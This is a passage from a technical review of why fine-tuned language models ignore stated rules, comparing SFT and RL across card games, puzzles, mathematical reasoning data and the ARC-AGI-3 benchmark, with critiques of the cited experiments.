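The minimum extra loss from ignoring the rule is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the rule, or how much the rule helps to predict the answer once the hand is known. If the rule never changes, this is zero. Suppose face cards count as 10 in half of the training prompts and as 5 in the other half, and the two rules always lead to different answers. A model that ignores the rule can then do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, which adds 0.69 nats to its loss per question.

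The same reasoning explains why Hu and colleagues could remove the addition program, which never varied, from their prompts with little effect.

SFT doesn't penalize a model for ignoring the rule, but that alone doesn't explain why training would push the model to ignore it. One plausible reason is that each update makes "10" more likely as the value of a J, whatever else is in the prompt, and no training example counteracts this. Lin and colleagues did not examine the models' internals to check this.

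To check whether the data were at fault, Chu and colleagues ran SFT on records that included failed attempts and the checking program's replies. Performance under the new card values still got worse. They concluded that the problem lies in the nature of SFT, and *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that the training objective, not data quality, is responsible. But the extra records varied only the attempts. J, Q and K still counted as 10 in all of them, so a model could ignore the rule and still fit the training data.

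### Varied rules and written steps

To train the model to use the rule in each prompt, Lin and colleagues varied the rule across training examples. In the box puzzle, each prompt named the four moves with random words and listed what each word meant. In the card game, J, Q and K all counted as 8, all counted as 9, or counted as 7, 8 and 9 respectively, depending on the prompt. The training data did not include the rules used in the tests.

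In a separate experiment, they kept the rule fixed and added written steps to the training answers. They then combined the two changes, and compared all of this with RL that started from a brief round of SFT on written steps. Each cell gives Llama's score first and Qwen's second, in per cent:

| Test | Answers only | Varied rules | Written steps | Both | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards: trained rule | 71 / 61 | 82 / 78 | 96 / 95 | 97 / 96 | 92 / 93 |
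| Cards: J, Q, K = 5 | 0 / 23 | 64 / 71 | 91 / 90 | 93 / 93 | 87 / 80 |
| Cards: J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | 0 / 6 | 6 / 7 | 86 / 86 | 89 / 89 | 76 / 80 |
| Cards: five in a hand | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 18 / 26 | 23 / 29 | 37 / 22 |
| Boxes: trained rule | 92 / 98 | 91 / 91 | 99 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 43 / 90 |
| Boxes: moves named 1 to 4 | 0 / 0 | 91 / 89 | 43 / 80 | 95 / 98 | 28 / 69 |
| Boxes: moves named by symbols | 0 / 0 | 85 / 84 | 21 / 22 | 99 / 100 | 10 / 55 |
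| Boxes: larger grid, two boxes | 8 / 19 | 12 / 9 | 24 / 28 | 30 / 40 | 2 / 10 |

Training on varied rules almost entirely fixed the models' failure to follow renamed moves. It also brought their score when face cards count as 5 close to their score on the trained rule, and they no longer solved any problems by the old rule. It helped little on harder problems, such as a larger grid with two boxes.

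The third row matters most for the dispute because it is the card test that Chu and colleagues used. With varied rules, both models scored only 6 or 7 per cent on it, although they did well when face cards counted as 5. The low scores must therefore come largely from the larger numbers, which the models could not handle without written steps. With those steps, both reached 86 per cent. So the original card test measured both rule-following and the handling of larger numbers, and a model could fail it even after reading the rule correctly.

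Training on written steps also fixed most of the rule-following failures in the card game, even though the training rule never varied. When face cards counted as 5, it worked better than training on varied rules. The reason isn't obvious. Writing out the card values can't explain the difference, because answers without steps list them too. The steps came from another language model and may refer back to the instructions more often than a bare answer does. Written steps were much less reliable in the box puzzle, where Llama followed the numbered moves in only 43 per cent of puzzles. Scored by the old rule, it still solved 32 per cent.

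The combination matched or beat RL on every test except five-card hands with Llama. Neither of the combined SFT models got above 29 per cent on five-card hands. A fifth card greatly increases the number of possible formulas, so these models had learned a way of searching that did not scale well.

This comparison shows that SFT can preserve and even improve rule-following, but it is less conclusive about whether SFT can replace RL. Lin and colleagues took the written steps from a copy of Qwen3-8B that they had first trained with RL on the same tasks. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones, so the successful SFT models were learning from an RL model's solutions. One of the RL runs was also a weak baseline, since Llama reached only 43 per cent with RL on the version of the box puzzle used in training, less than half its score after SFT on answers alone. For every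 method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on the tests themselves, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

### Why RL lost less

Chu and colleagues trained their RL models under one fixed rule too, so the models earned no extra reward for reading it. Training on prompts whose rule never changes can explain how SFT models came to ignore the rule, but not why RL models kept reading it.

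Part of the answer is probably that RL trains a model on its own attempts. At the start, those attempts come from a model that still reads the prompt. RL makes the successful ones more likely, and nothing about this particularly discourages reading the prompt. SFT pushes the model towards text that someone else wrote. *RL's Razor* (2025) separated this difference from another, which is that RL can also learn from wrong answers. It compared four methods on science questions. Two used the model's own attempts and two used a fixed set of answers, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own attempts kept it closer to the base model for the same gain in accuracy, and this closeness predicted how little it forgot.

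Lin and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by adding a penalty to SFT for changing the model's weights. This helped with new rules but lowered accuracy on the trained rule. In the box puzzle, the strongest penalty raised Llama's score with numbered moves from 0 to 62 per cent and lowered its score on the trained rule from 92 to 77 per cent. In the card game, the best result with face cards at 5 was only 18 per cent, and accuracy on the trained rule fell by half. Penalising all changes keeps the model close to the base model, which preserves the habit of reading the rule but also prevents the model from learning the game.

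Training on its own attempts may also help a model solve harder problems. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), models learned Countdown, an arithmetic game, from a stronger model. Those that trained on more of their own attempts were 10 to 15 per cent more successful on harder versions. The game's rules stayed the same, though, so this result isn't direct evidence about rule overfitting.

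The comparison also depends on when SFT stops. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) reran the card and navigation tasks and tested many checkpoints. In the card game, Llama had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, and its accuracy under the new card values peaked at checkpoint 140. That accuracy then declined until SFT ended at checkpoint 1,100, while accuracy on the trained rule kept rising. RL after SFT recovered much of the lost accuracy but rarely beat the earlier peak. On this account, RL mostly repairs damage from excessive SFT.

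The repair worked only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40 to 80 per cent of its training problems. RL has little to learn from when a model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. Jin and colleagues found the peak from the OOD scores. A developer who can test only on the old rule would see steady improvement and have no reason to stop at checkpoint 140. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also slightly overstates SFT's performance. Their finding weakens the claim that SFT can't generalise to new rules, but it doesn't give developers a practical way to choose the right checkpoint.

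In February 2026, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, proposed an explanation based on the training data. A common form of RL samples a group of attempts at each question and scores each attempt against the others:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward for attempt $k$, and $A_k$ determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that attempt. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If three of eight attempts succeed, $A_k$ is about 1.29 for each success and −0.77 for each failure. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, $A_k$ is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore trains almost entirely on questions of medium difficulty, whereas SFT also trains on questions the model can't yet solve.

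Lu and colleagues ran SFT on only the medium-difficulty questions, using models that classify images and locate objects in them. Averaged over four OOD tests, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.4 per cent, compared with 57.6 for SFT on all the questions and 59.5 for RL. Keeping the easy questions too raised the score to 61.1. Hard questions lowered accuracy even when they made up only 5 per cent of the training data, with a drop of 3.7 points on one set of artistic images.

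This shows that part of RL's advantage can come from the choice of questions. But the OOD tests used unfamiliar kinds of images and descriptions without changing any rule. Removing hard hands from the card game would leave J, Q and K counting as 10 in all the remaining prompts, so the model could still ignore the rule without penalty. The figures also fit the view that RL mainly avoids damage, because the same model averaged 59.1 per cent on the four OOD tests before this stage of training, almost the same as after RL.

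The amount of data may also matter. In these comparisons, RL often trains on eight times as many attempts per question as SFT, and *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* reports that matching the amount of data largely removed RL's advantage outside mathematics.

RL also does not always protect a model from narrow training. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) studies agents that work through a computer's command line. After SFT on a narrow range of tasks, RL raised their scores on familiar tasks but lowered them on new ones. When the SFT data were more diverse, the same RL improved both. Of these explanations, training on the model's own attempts best accounts for how RL preserved rule-following under a fixed prompt, though such training can preserve only what the model still does when RL begins.

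### Different rules in every question

In the card game, SFT and RL both used a fixed rule. *RuleReasoner* (Liu, Li and Zheng, 2025) compared the two methods on data whose rules vary from question to question. In one test question, the rules are that cold things are green, green things are smart and smart things are furry, and the model has to decide whether Dave, who is cold, is furry. A model trained with either method would do poorly if it ignored the rules.

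The training set covers eight kinds of reasoning task, and the researchers shuffled the order of the rules so that position gave nothing away. They trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on three benchmarks outside the training set:

| Training | ID average (%) | OOD average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 81.9 | 66.6 |
| Ordinary RL | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| RuleReasoner | 84.0 | 81.7 |

SFT did better than ordinary RL on familiar tasks and worse on the new benchmarks. In the first row, however, the ID figure matches models that each specialised in one task, while the OOD figure comes from a model trained on all eight.

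RuleReasoner is also RL, with a different way of choosing questions. It keeps a running average $r$ of the reward on each kind of task and gives that task the weight

$$e^{(1-r)/\tau} + \epsilon$$

With the main settings of $\tau = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a task with an average reward of 0.2 gets a weight of about 5.1 and one with 0.9 gets about 1.3, so the next batch draws nearly four times as many samples from the lower-reward task. This weighting improved the OOD average by about 6 points over ordinary RL.

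In one of the three OOD benchmarks, the solver must work out the order of several objects from clues about their positions. The training set contains puzzles of the same type, so this benchmark is hardly out of distribution. RuleReasoner scored 99.6 per cent on it, compared with 76.6 and 68.9 per cent on the other two, which include longer chains of logic and puzzles with many constraints.

The gap between SFT and RL was largest on those two benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also trained one model with SFT and one with RL on questions arranged from easy to hard. SFT scored 89.2 per cent on the ordering puzzles and RL scored 96.0 per cent. On the other two, SFT scored 31.8 and 17.7 per cent, while RL scored 72.2 and 63.5 per cent. Varying the stated rules therefore does not always make SFT as good as RL.

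But the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. During training, the RL model tried each question 64 times, whereas the SFT models imitated another model's solutions. The two SFT runs also had very different OOD averages, 66.6 and 46.2, so the SFT setup matters a great deal. And because the scores count only final answers, a model that read the right rules but made a mistake in a long deduction would score the same as one that ignored them.

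Liu and colleagues used questions about family relationships to test how the presentation of the rules affects the model. The model did best when the rules came in the order it needed them, and less well when they came in random order. Its performance dropped most when the prompt also contained irrelevant rules, which is similar to what Yu, Cao and colleagues found with their large pools of invented rules.

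### Stated rules and unstated rules

Ignoring a stated rule is a different failure from inventing Ana's birthplace. In the card game, the model disregards the correct rule in the prompt, whereas Ana's prompt contains no rule and the model has to think of the school on its own. Both models repeat a trained pattern, but they need different remedies. Varied prompts teach a model to use stated rules, but even a model that has seen many values for J can't work out J's value in a new game if the prompt leaves it out.

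Some questions in *RuleReasoner* leave rules unstated. For example, one places an owl leftmost on a branch and a robin to the right of a hawk, and the model has to apply the logic of left and right without being given it. But that logic is common knowledge, and every ordering puzzle in the training set uses something similar, so the model doesn't have to choose between a familiar rule and an unfamiliar one.

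A model can also identify a stated condition and then reject it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* gives the example of a well-known rabbit-breeding puzzle in which the number of rabbits follows the Fibonacci sequence. The altered version makes the first pair permanently infertile, so the number never changes. One reasoning model rejected this as too trivial, assumed the infertility was only temporary, and returned to the usual solution. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. Frozen prompts can't fully explain the reasoning model's error, because it had identified the condition.

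Strong recent models that have not been fine-tuned on a single fixed rule can follow unusual instructions very reliably. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested models on a translation task that gave words unusual meanings. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 used the supplied meaning in more than 99 per cent of trials, except when the prompt told it to ignore that meaning, in which case it never used it. With reasoning off, it used the meaning in 29 per cent of the trials that told it not to. Two smaller Qwen3 models became less responsive to instructions with reasoning on and used the supplied meaning in almost every trial, including the great majority of those that told them to ignore it.

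Researchers could distinguish the two failures in a model that invents birthplaces by asking about Ana twice, once as before and once with the school rule written in the prompt. If the model answers correctly only when the prompt includes the rule, it can follow the rule but doesn't apply it otherwise. If it invents a birthplace both times, it is failing to follow a stated rule, and training on varied rules would be sensible to try.

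## Long mathematical solutions and larger models

The models in the card game were trained on one narrow task, often with answers but no working. Developers of reasoning models usually start with long worked solutions to many different problems, which a stronger model writes and a program checks. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues trained models on solutions of this kind and tested them on subjects outside the training data.

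### Eight passes over 20,480 problems

Ren and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write long solutions to 20,480 mathematics problems and kept only the solutions with a correct final answer. In each solution, the model tries and checks ideas at length, then writes a tidy summary. They then ran SFT on these solutions for eight passes, starting from pretrained models with no instruction training. The ID tests were new mathematics problems. The OOD tests covered other subjects and included LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

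After one pass through the training data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics but had gained little in other subjects, and it was worse at following instructions. With more passes, most of the OOD scores recovered and then rose above those of the base model. Stopping after one pass would therefore have led to the usual finding that SFT doesn't generalise. The Granite and Gemma model families also improved late in training, although Gemma's progress was less regular.

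The models' responses grew much longer early in training, when scores were lowest, and became shorter as scores recovered. Early checkpoints wrote very long responses that kept exploring unproductive paths, while later ones checked their work more and wandered less. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model learns the verbosity of long solutions before it learns the reasoning. Some of the drop in scores may also have occurred because a rambling response can reach the limit of 32,768 tokens without giving an answer. Either way, response length is a useful warning sign because a developer can track it without any OOD test.

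The final scores depended heavily on what the solutions looked like. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Training data | MATH500, ID (%) | LiveCodeBench, OOD (%) | GPQA-Diamond, OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Long solutions | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Summaries only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Short human-written solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| Long solutions to a number game | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

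Part of the gain could come from learning the answer format, since a base model often fails to answer in the format a test expects. But training on the summaries alone should also teach the format, and it raised the science score by only 4 points, compared with 19 for the full solutions. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the exploratory reasoning.

The number game is Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its solutions contain no science or programming, yet both scores rose. Ren and colleagues attribute the gains to procedures that transfer, such as backtracking and checking. But InternLM2.5-20B gained less than a point on MATH500 from the same data, so the game may mainly prompt a model to use knowledge and habits it already has from pretraining.

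### Poor solutions, small models and too much training

The short human-written solutions covered the same mathematics problems as the long ones, but many left out steps. Training on them lowered all three scores in the table, and the programming score fell by almost half. Ren and colleagues blame the quality of the solutions. Another possibility is that human solutions are unlike what the model would write. In their survey of reasoning SFT, Yu and colleagues cite evidence that solutions paraphrased by a language model can be better training data than human-written ones, even when the paraphrases contain errors. That result is hard to explain by differences in correctness.

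With the same data and schedule, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters recovered less fully than the 14-billion-parameter model. On every test, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, either barely improved or got worse, and its responses stayed long. This is a reason to be cautious about the many experiments on rule overfitting that use models of about this size or smaller.

When the number of updates was fixed, repeated training on fewer solutions helped more than a single pass over many. Eight passes over 2,500 solutions gave a science score of 59.9 per cent, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8 per cent, barely above the base model. Ruan and colleagues had recommended stopping after one to four passes. According to Ren and colleagues, long solutions are harder to fit. This may be why they need more passes.

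Overtraining was still possible. Sixteen passes did no harm when the updates shrank over the run, as they normally do. When the updates stayed the same size, some OOD scores fell slightly towards the end. When they were constant but twice as large, nearly everything got worse, including mathematics, and responses grew longer again.

The long solutions had one serious cost: they made all three main models considerably more likely to comply with harmful requests.

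### A new subject is not a new rule

These results rebut the broad claim that SFT only memorises, which Chu and colleagues had drawn from the card game and street navigation. Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with a common form of RL, using the same base model, problems and number of updates, and SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests. This shows that SFT can generalise to other subjects, but not that it is better than RL in general, because they did not match the total computation.

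This result is much weaker evidence about rule overfitting. A chemistry question in GPQA-Diamond needs rules of chemistry, which the model learned in pretraining, and it learned no competing rule from the mathematics solutions. The test therefore didn't require a rule that was missing from the training data. If every citizenship example in its training data reasoned from the person's birthplace, a model could gain 19 points in science and still start from the birthplace on every citizenship question.

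There is also little reason to expect a similar recovery when the training rule never changes, because the model can then ignore the rule and still do well in training. In the card game, Jin and colleagues saw the reverse pattern: performance under the new card values peaked early and then declined for a long time. However, their models learned from much shorter answers, and Lin and colleagues found that written steps preserved rule-following in the card game even under a fixed rule. Long solutions might therefore help with changed rules too. Training on the card game for many passes with solutions like those of Ren and colleagues would show whether they do.

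### When the easier solutions teach less

Even among long, correct solutions, some train much better models than others. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, gave about 500,000 mathematics problems to two strong open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. They fine-tuned four base models on each model's solutions, then tested them on five sets of new mathematics problems. These tests were in-distribution by subject, though many of the problems came from hard competitions.

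| Base model | Average after DeepSeek-R1 solutions (%) | Average after gpt-oss solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The DeepSeek-R1 solutions were easier to fit. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on them, compared with about 0.6 on the gpt-oss solutions, but the models trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions were weaker every time. Neither training for longer nor allowing longer responses at test time closed the gap.

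The lower loss on the DeepSeek-R1 solutions is mostly an effect of averaging. Most tokens in a long solution are routine, such as the digits of a simple sum, and have almost no loss. The loss is concentrated in words that determine where the argument goes next, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in the DeepSeek-R1 solutions and "Thus" and "yields" in those from gpt-oss. After training, these words had fairly similar average losses, 1.5 in one set and 1.8 in the other, but the DeepSeek-R1 solutions have more routine text between them. As a simplified example, suppose each of these words has a loss of 1.6 and all other tokens have none. A solution in which they make up 15 per cent of the text then has an average loss of 0.24, and one in which they make up 35 per cent has an average loss of 0.56. The first appears better learned, though the model is equally unsure at each of these words in both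 solutions.

Li and colleagues then had another model label each step. In the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, 33.3 per cent of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0 per cent developed the current one. For gpt-oss, the figures were 22.5 and 74.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 also tended to propose one idea after another before working either out, and the models trained on its solutions learned to do the same. Some kept returning to approaches that had already failed.

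To test whether the extra branches helped training, the researchers deleted a random 10 per cent of the steps from every solution and trained the models again. Models trained on gpt-oss solutions got clearly worse, as expected if each step depends on the last. Those trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions did almost as well as before, and improved on a few tests.

Removing the most heavily branching solutions helped more. Li and colleagues ranked the DeepSeek-R1 solutions by how many of their steps contained words like "Perhaps" or "Alternatively". In all nine comparisons, training on the less branching part gave better results than training on the full set, and training on the more branching part gave worse ones. Qwen3-8B improved from 57.4 to 59.6 per cent with half the data. This gain closed about two fifths of the gap to its score with gpt-oss solutions, so branching explains part of the difference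 between the teachers but probably not all of it. Length doesn't explain the difference. Dropping the longest fifth of the solutions lowered the averages by 2.9 to 6.5 points, perhaps because the longest solutions belong to the hardest problems.

This doesn't necessarily count against the trial-and-error answers that Zhang and colleagues used on KnowReason. Abandoned paths in those answers end for a stated reason, a missing fact, whereas many of DeepSeek-R1's branches end before anything has gone wrong. Verifying and backtracking together made up under 5 per cent of the steps from either teacher, so Li and colleagues mostly measured how often a model switches approach and barely measured how well it recovers from an error.

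### Teaching when a theorem applies

None of this training teaches a model when a method is valid. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*. They describe a failure very close to rule overfitting, called premise oversight, in which a model applies a theorem without checking its conditions. In one test, they told models the size of an angle in a triangle and asked whether Pythagoras' theorem applied. The answer is yes only at 90 degrees, but models leaned towards yes at other angles too, especially if the question contained the words "right angle". In another common failure, the model chose the right theorem but applied its conclusion to the wrong line or angle.

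Their remedy, Theorem-SFT, replaces worked problems with descriptions of theorems. Each description states the theorem's conditions, explains which object plays which role, gives the idea behind the theorem, and includes counterexamples where it fails. Peng and colleagues extracted about 6,400 theorems from the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and 3,800 from a set of geometry questions. They added over 8,000 chains that each combine two to five theorems. The counterexamples matter most here because they penalise a model that applies a theorem everywhere, just as a case like Ana's would penalise a model that applies the birthplace rule everywhere.

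| Model | Test | Base (%) | Ordinary SFT (%) | Theorem-SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GeoQA (geometry with diagrams) | 49.5 | 38.8 | 66.9 |

The gains are large, and the gain on diagram questions is striking because the theorem training used only text. Updating just the network's feed-forward layers, which other research links to stored facts, worked about as well, and slightly better on those questions.

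It is less clear whether the models now check a theorem's conditions, because these scores come from ordinary problems, where the usual theorem usually applies. Peng and colleagues also changed all the content of the training text at once, so the counterexamples may have contributed a lot or very little. Ordinary SFT was also a weak baseline, since it left both Llama models worse than before, much as short solutions did in the experiments by Ren and colleagues.

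The worked examples are a further reason for doubt. In a geometry problem that Peng and colleagues count as a success, two sides AB and BC are equal, which makes the angles at A and C equal. The trained model declares the angles at A and B equal instead, citing the right theorem, and still arrives at the correct 28 degrees. This is the very error of attaching a conclusion to the wrong angle that the training was meant to cure. In another success the model has to solve

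$$(x-3)^3 + (x-7)^3 = (2x-10)^3$$

The model writes 400x where the expansion of the right-hand side contains 600x, then produces a factorisation that doesn't follow from its own equation but is correct for the original one. It may have memorised the answer or the factors. A better test would pair each theorem with two problems, one that meets its conditions and one that narrowly fails to, and check whether the model treats them differently.

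### Old methods on changed problems

Huang and colleagues ran roughly this kind of test with altered competition problems, published in February 2025. When a small edit made the original method fail, all 18 models scored about 10 to 25 points lower. Those models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but two details are relevant to how habits show up.

One edited problem asked for the smallest whole number satisfying an equation, where the original had asked for all such numbers. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini worked out the values correctly but then listed several, as the original problem had asked.

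When the prompt included the original problem with its solution, the large models solved many edited problems they had missed, but they also failed many they had solved. The net gain was under 5 points for most models. The solution contained useful mathematics but also a method that no longer worked, and models couldn't reliably use the mathematics without also applying the method.

Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, removed almost all the mathematical difficulty. They described a penalty shoot-out with five shots per side and asked models who won. In some versions a team scores by missing, the lowest score wins, or the players shoot the net at the ball. The prompt includes the rules, and solving the problem never takes more than counting to five.

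Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and one from Nvidia, made no mistakes under any of the rules. Twelve models without extended reasoning did well but not perfectly. The seven more expensive ones averaged 93.7 per cent under normal rules and 84.6 per cent when misses scored. The worst, Gemma 2 27B, fell from 81 per cent to 48 per cent. Unless a game is a draw, reversing the scoring changes the winner, so wrong answers could have shown whether a model was using the normal rule. But Albright and colleagues report only accuracy, and they accept that the errors may be due to chance.

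They also found, to their surprise, that three correct examples in the prompt made models less accurate. When misses scored, the average over all the models fell from 90.7 to 77.8 per cent. Much of this drop could come from the choice of questions, because those asked with examples came from the half that models had found harder. If every earlier mistake fell in that half, accuracy on it without examples would have been 81.4 per cent, and the examples would account for only 3.6 points of the drop. This explanation fits the reasoning models less well, because they had made no mistakes on either half without examples. With examples they scored 99 per cent under normal rules and 91 when misses scored. So even correct examples can cause errors in a model that would have followed the written rule without them, and nobody has established why.

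### Games without instructions

The strongest current models can work out rules for themselves, which is harder than following an odd rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests this with small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided resemblances to existing games, and they made the private games used for official scores deliberately different from the public ones.

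A score measures efficiency as well as success. If a capable human newcomer needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above human efficiency and more weight on later levels. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many would earn 1 per cent. In March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

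By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used a standard setup that lets a model carry forward notes it selects. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize result quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Faisal, in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and others reported that it scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

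The setup makes a large difference to the score. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own setup. Memory probably explains much of the difference, because a model that loses what its earlier moves revealed can't work out a rule from them, however well it reasons. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model scored three times as high once it could keep its previous reasoning and condense it when it grew too long.

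A setup can also contain knowledge of particular games. The foundation hired researchers to write aids for three public games, then tested them on other games. One aid raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. This is also a kind of overfitting, done by the people who wrote the aid. The standard setup avoids it, so 70.3 per cent is the more informative number here.

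A model that could only repeat reasoning paths from its training would make little progress in these games. Astra kept a compact record of how each game worked, in one case noting the position of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and planned from that record. The experiments on small transformers show how narrow training data can limit a small network, but they can't establish a general limit on language models, because models with far more varied training can learn a new rule and act on it within the same session.

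However, OpenAI may have trained its models on large numbers of similar games. The foundation believes something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because a Gemini model used their colour code without being told it. Practice on similar games wouldn't reveal the rules of a private one, but it could teach a model a way of looking for rules that works less well elsewhere. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also calls the robustness of the ability the key open question.

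The scores also reflect both finding a rule and using it. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes separating these by running the same game with and without its rules in the prompt. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished seven of eight levels with the rules and two without, so most of its trouble was in finding the rules. This is only one game, and the run without rules was shorter.

More importantly, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure the effect of narrow fine-tuning. Its games are new by design, so there is no trained rule for a model to misapply. Nobody fine-tuned Astra on one fixed rule before it played, and a model may lose its ability to learn new rules after such training. The effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on the data, as two Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters show. Training on varied long solutions improved one of them in subjects it had not trained for. Zhao and colleagues trained the other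 on a few letter operations, and it could hardly ever combine them in a new way. The equivalent experiment on a frontier model would be to fine-tune it on thousands of games that share one rule, then change the rule and test whether the model detects the change.
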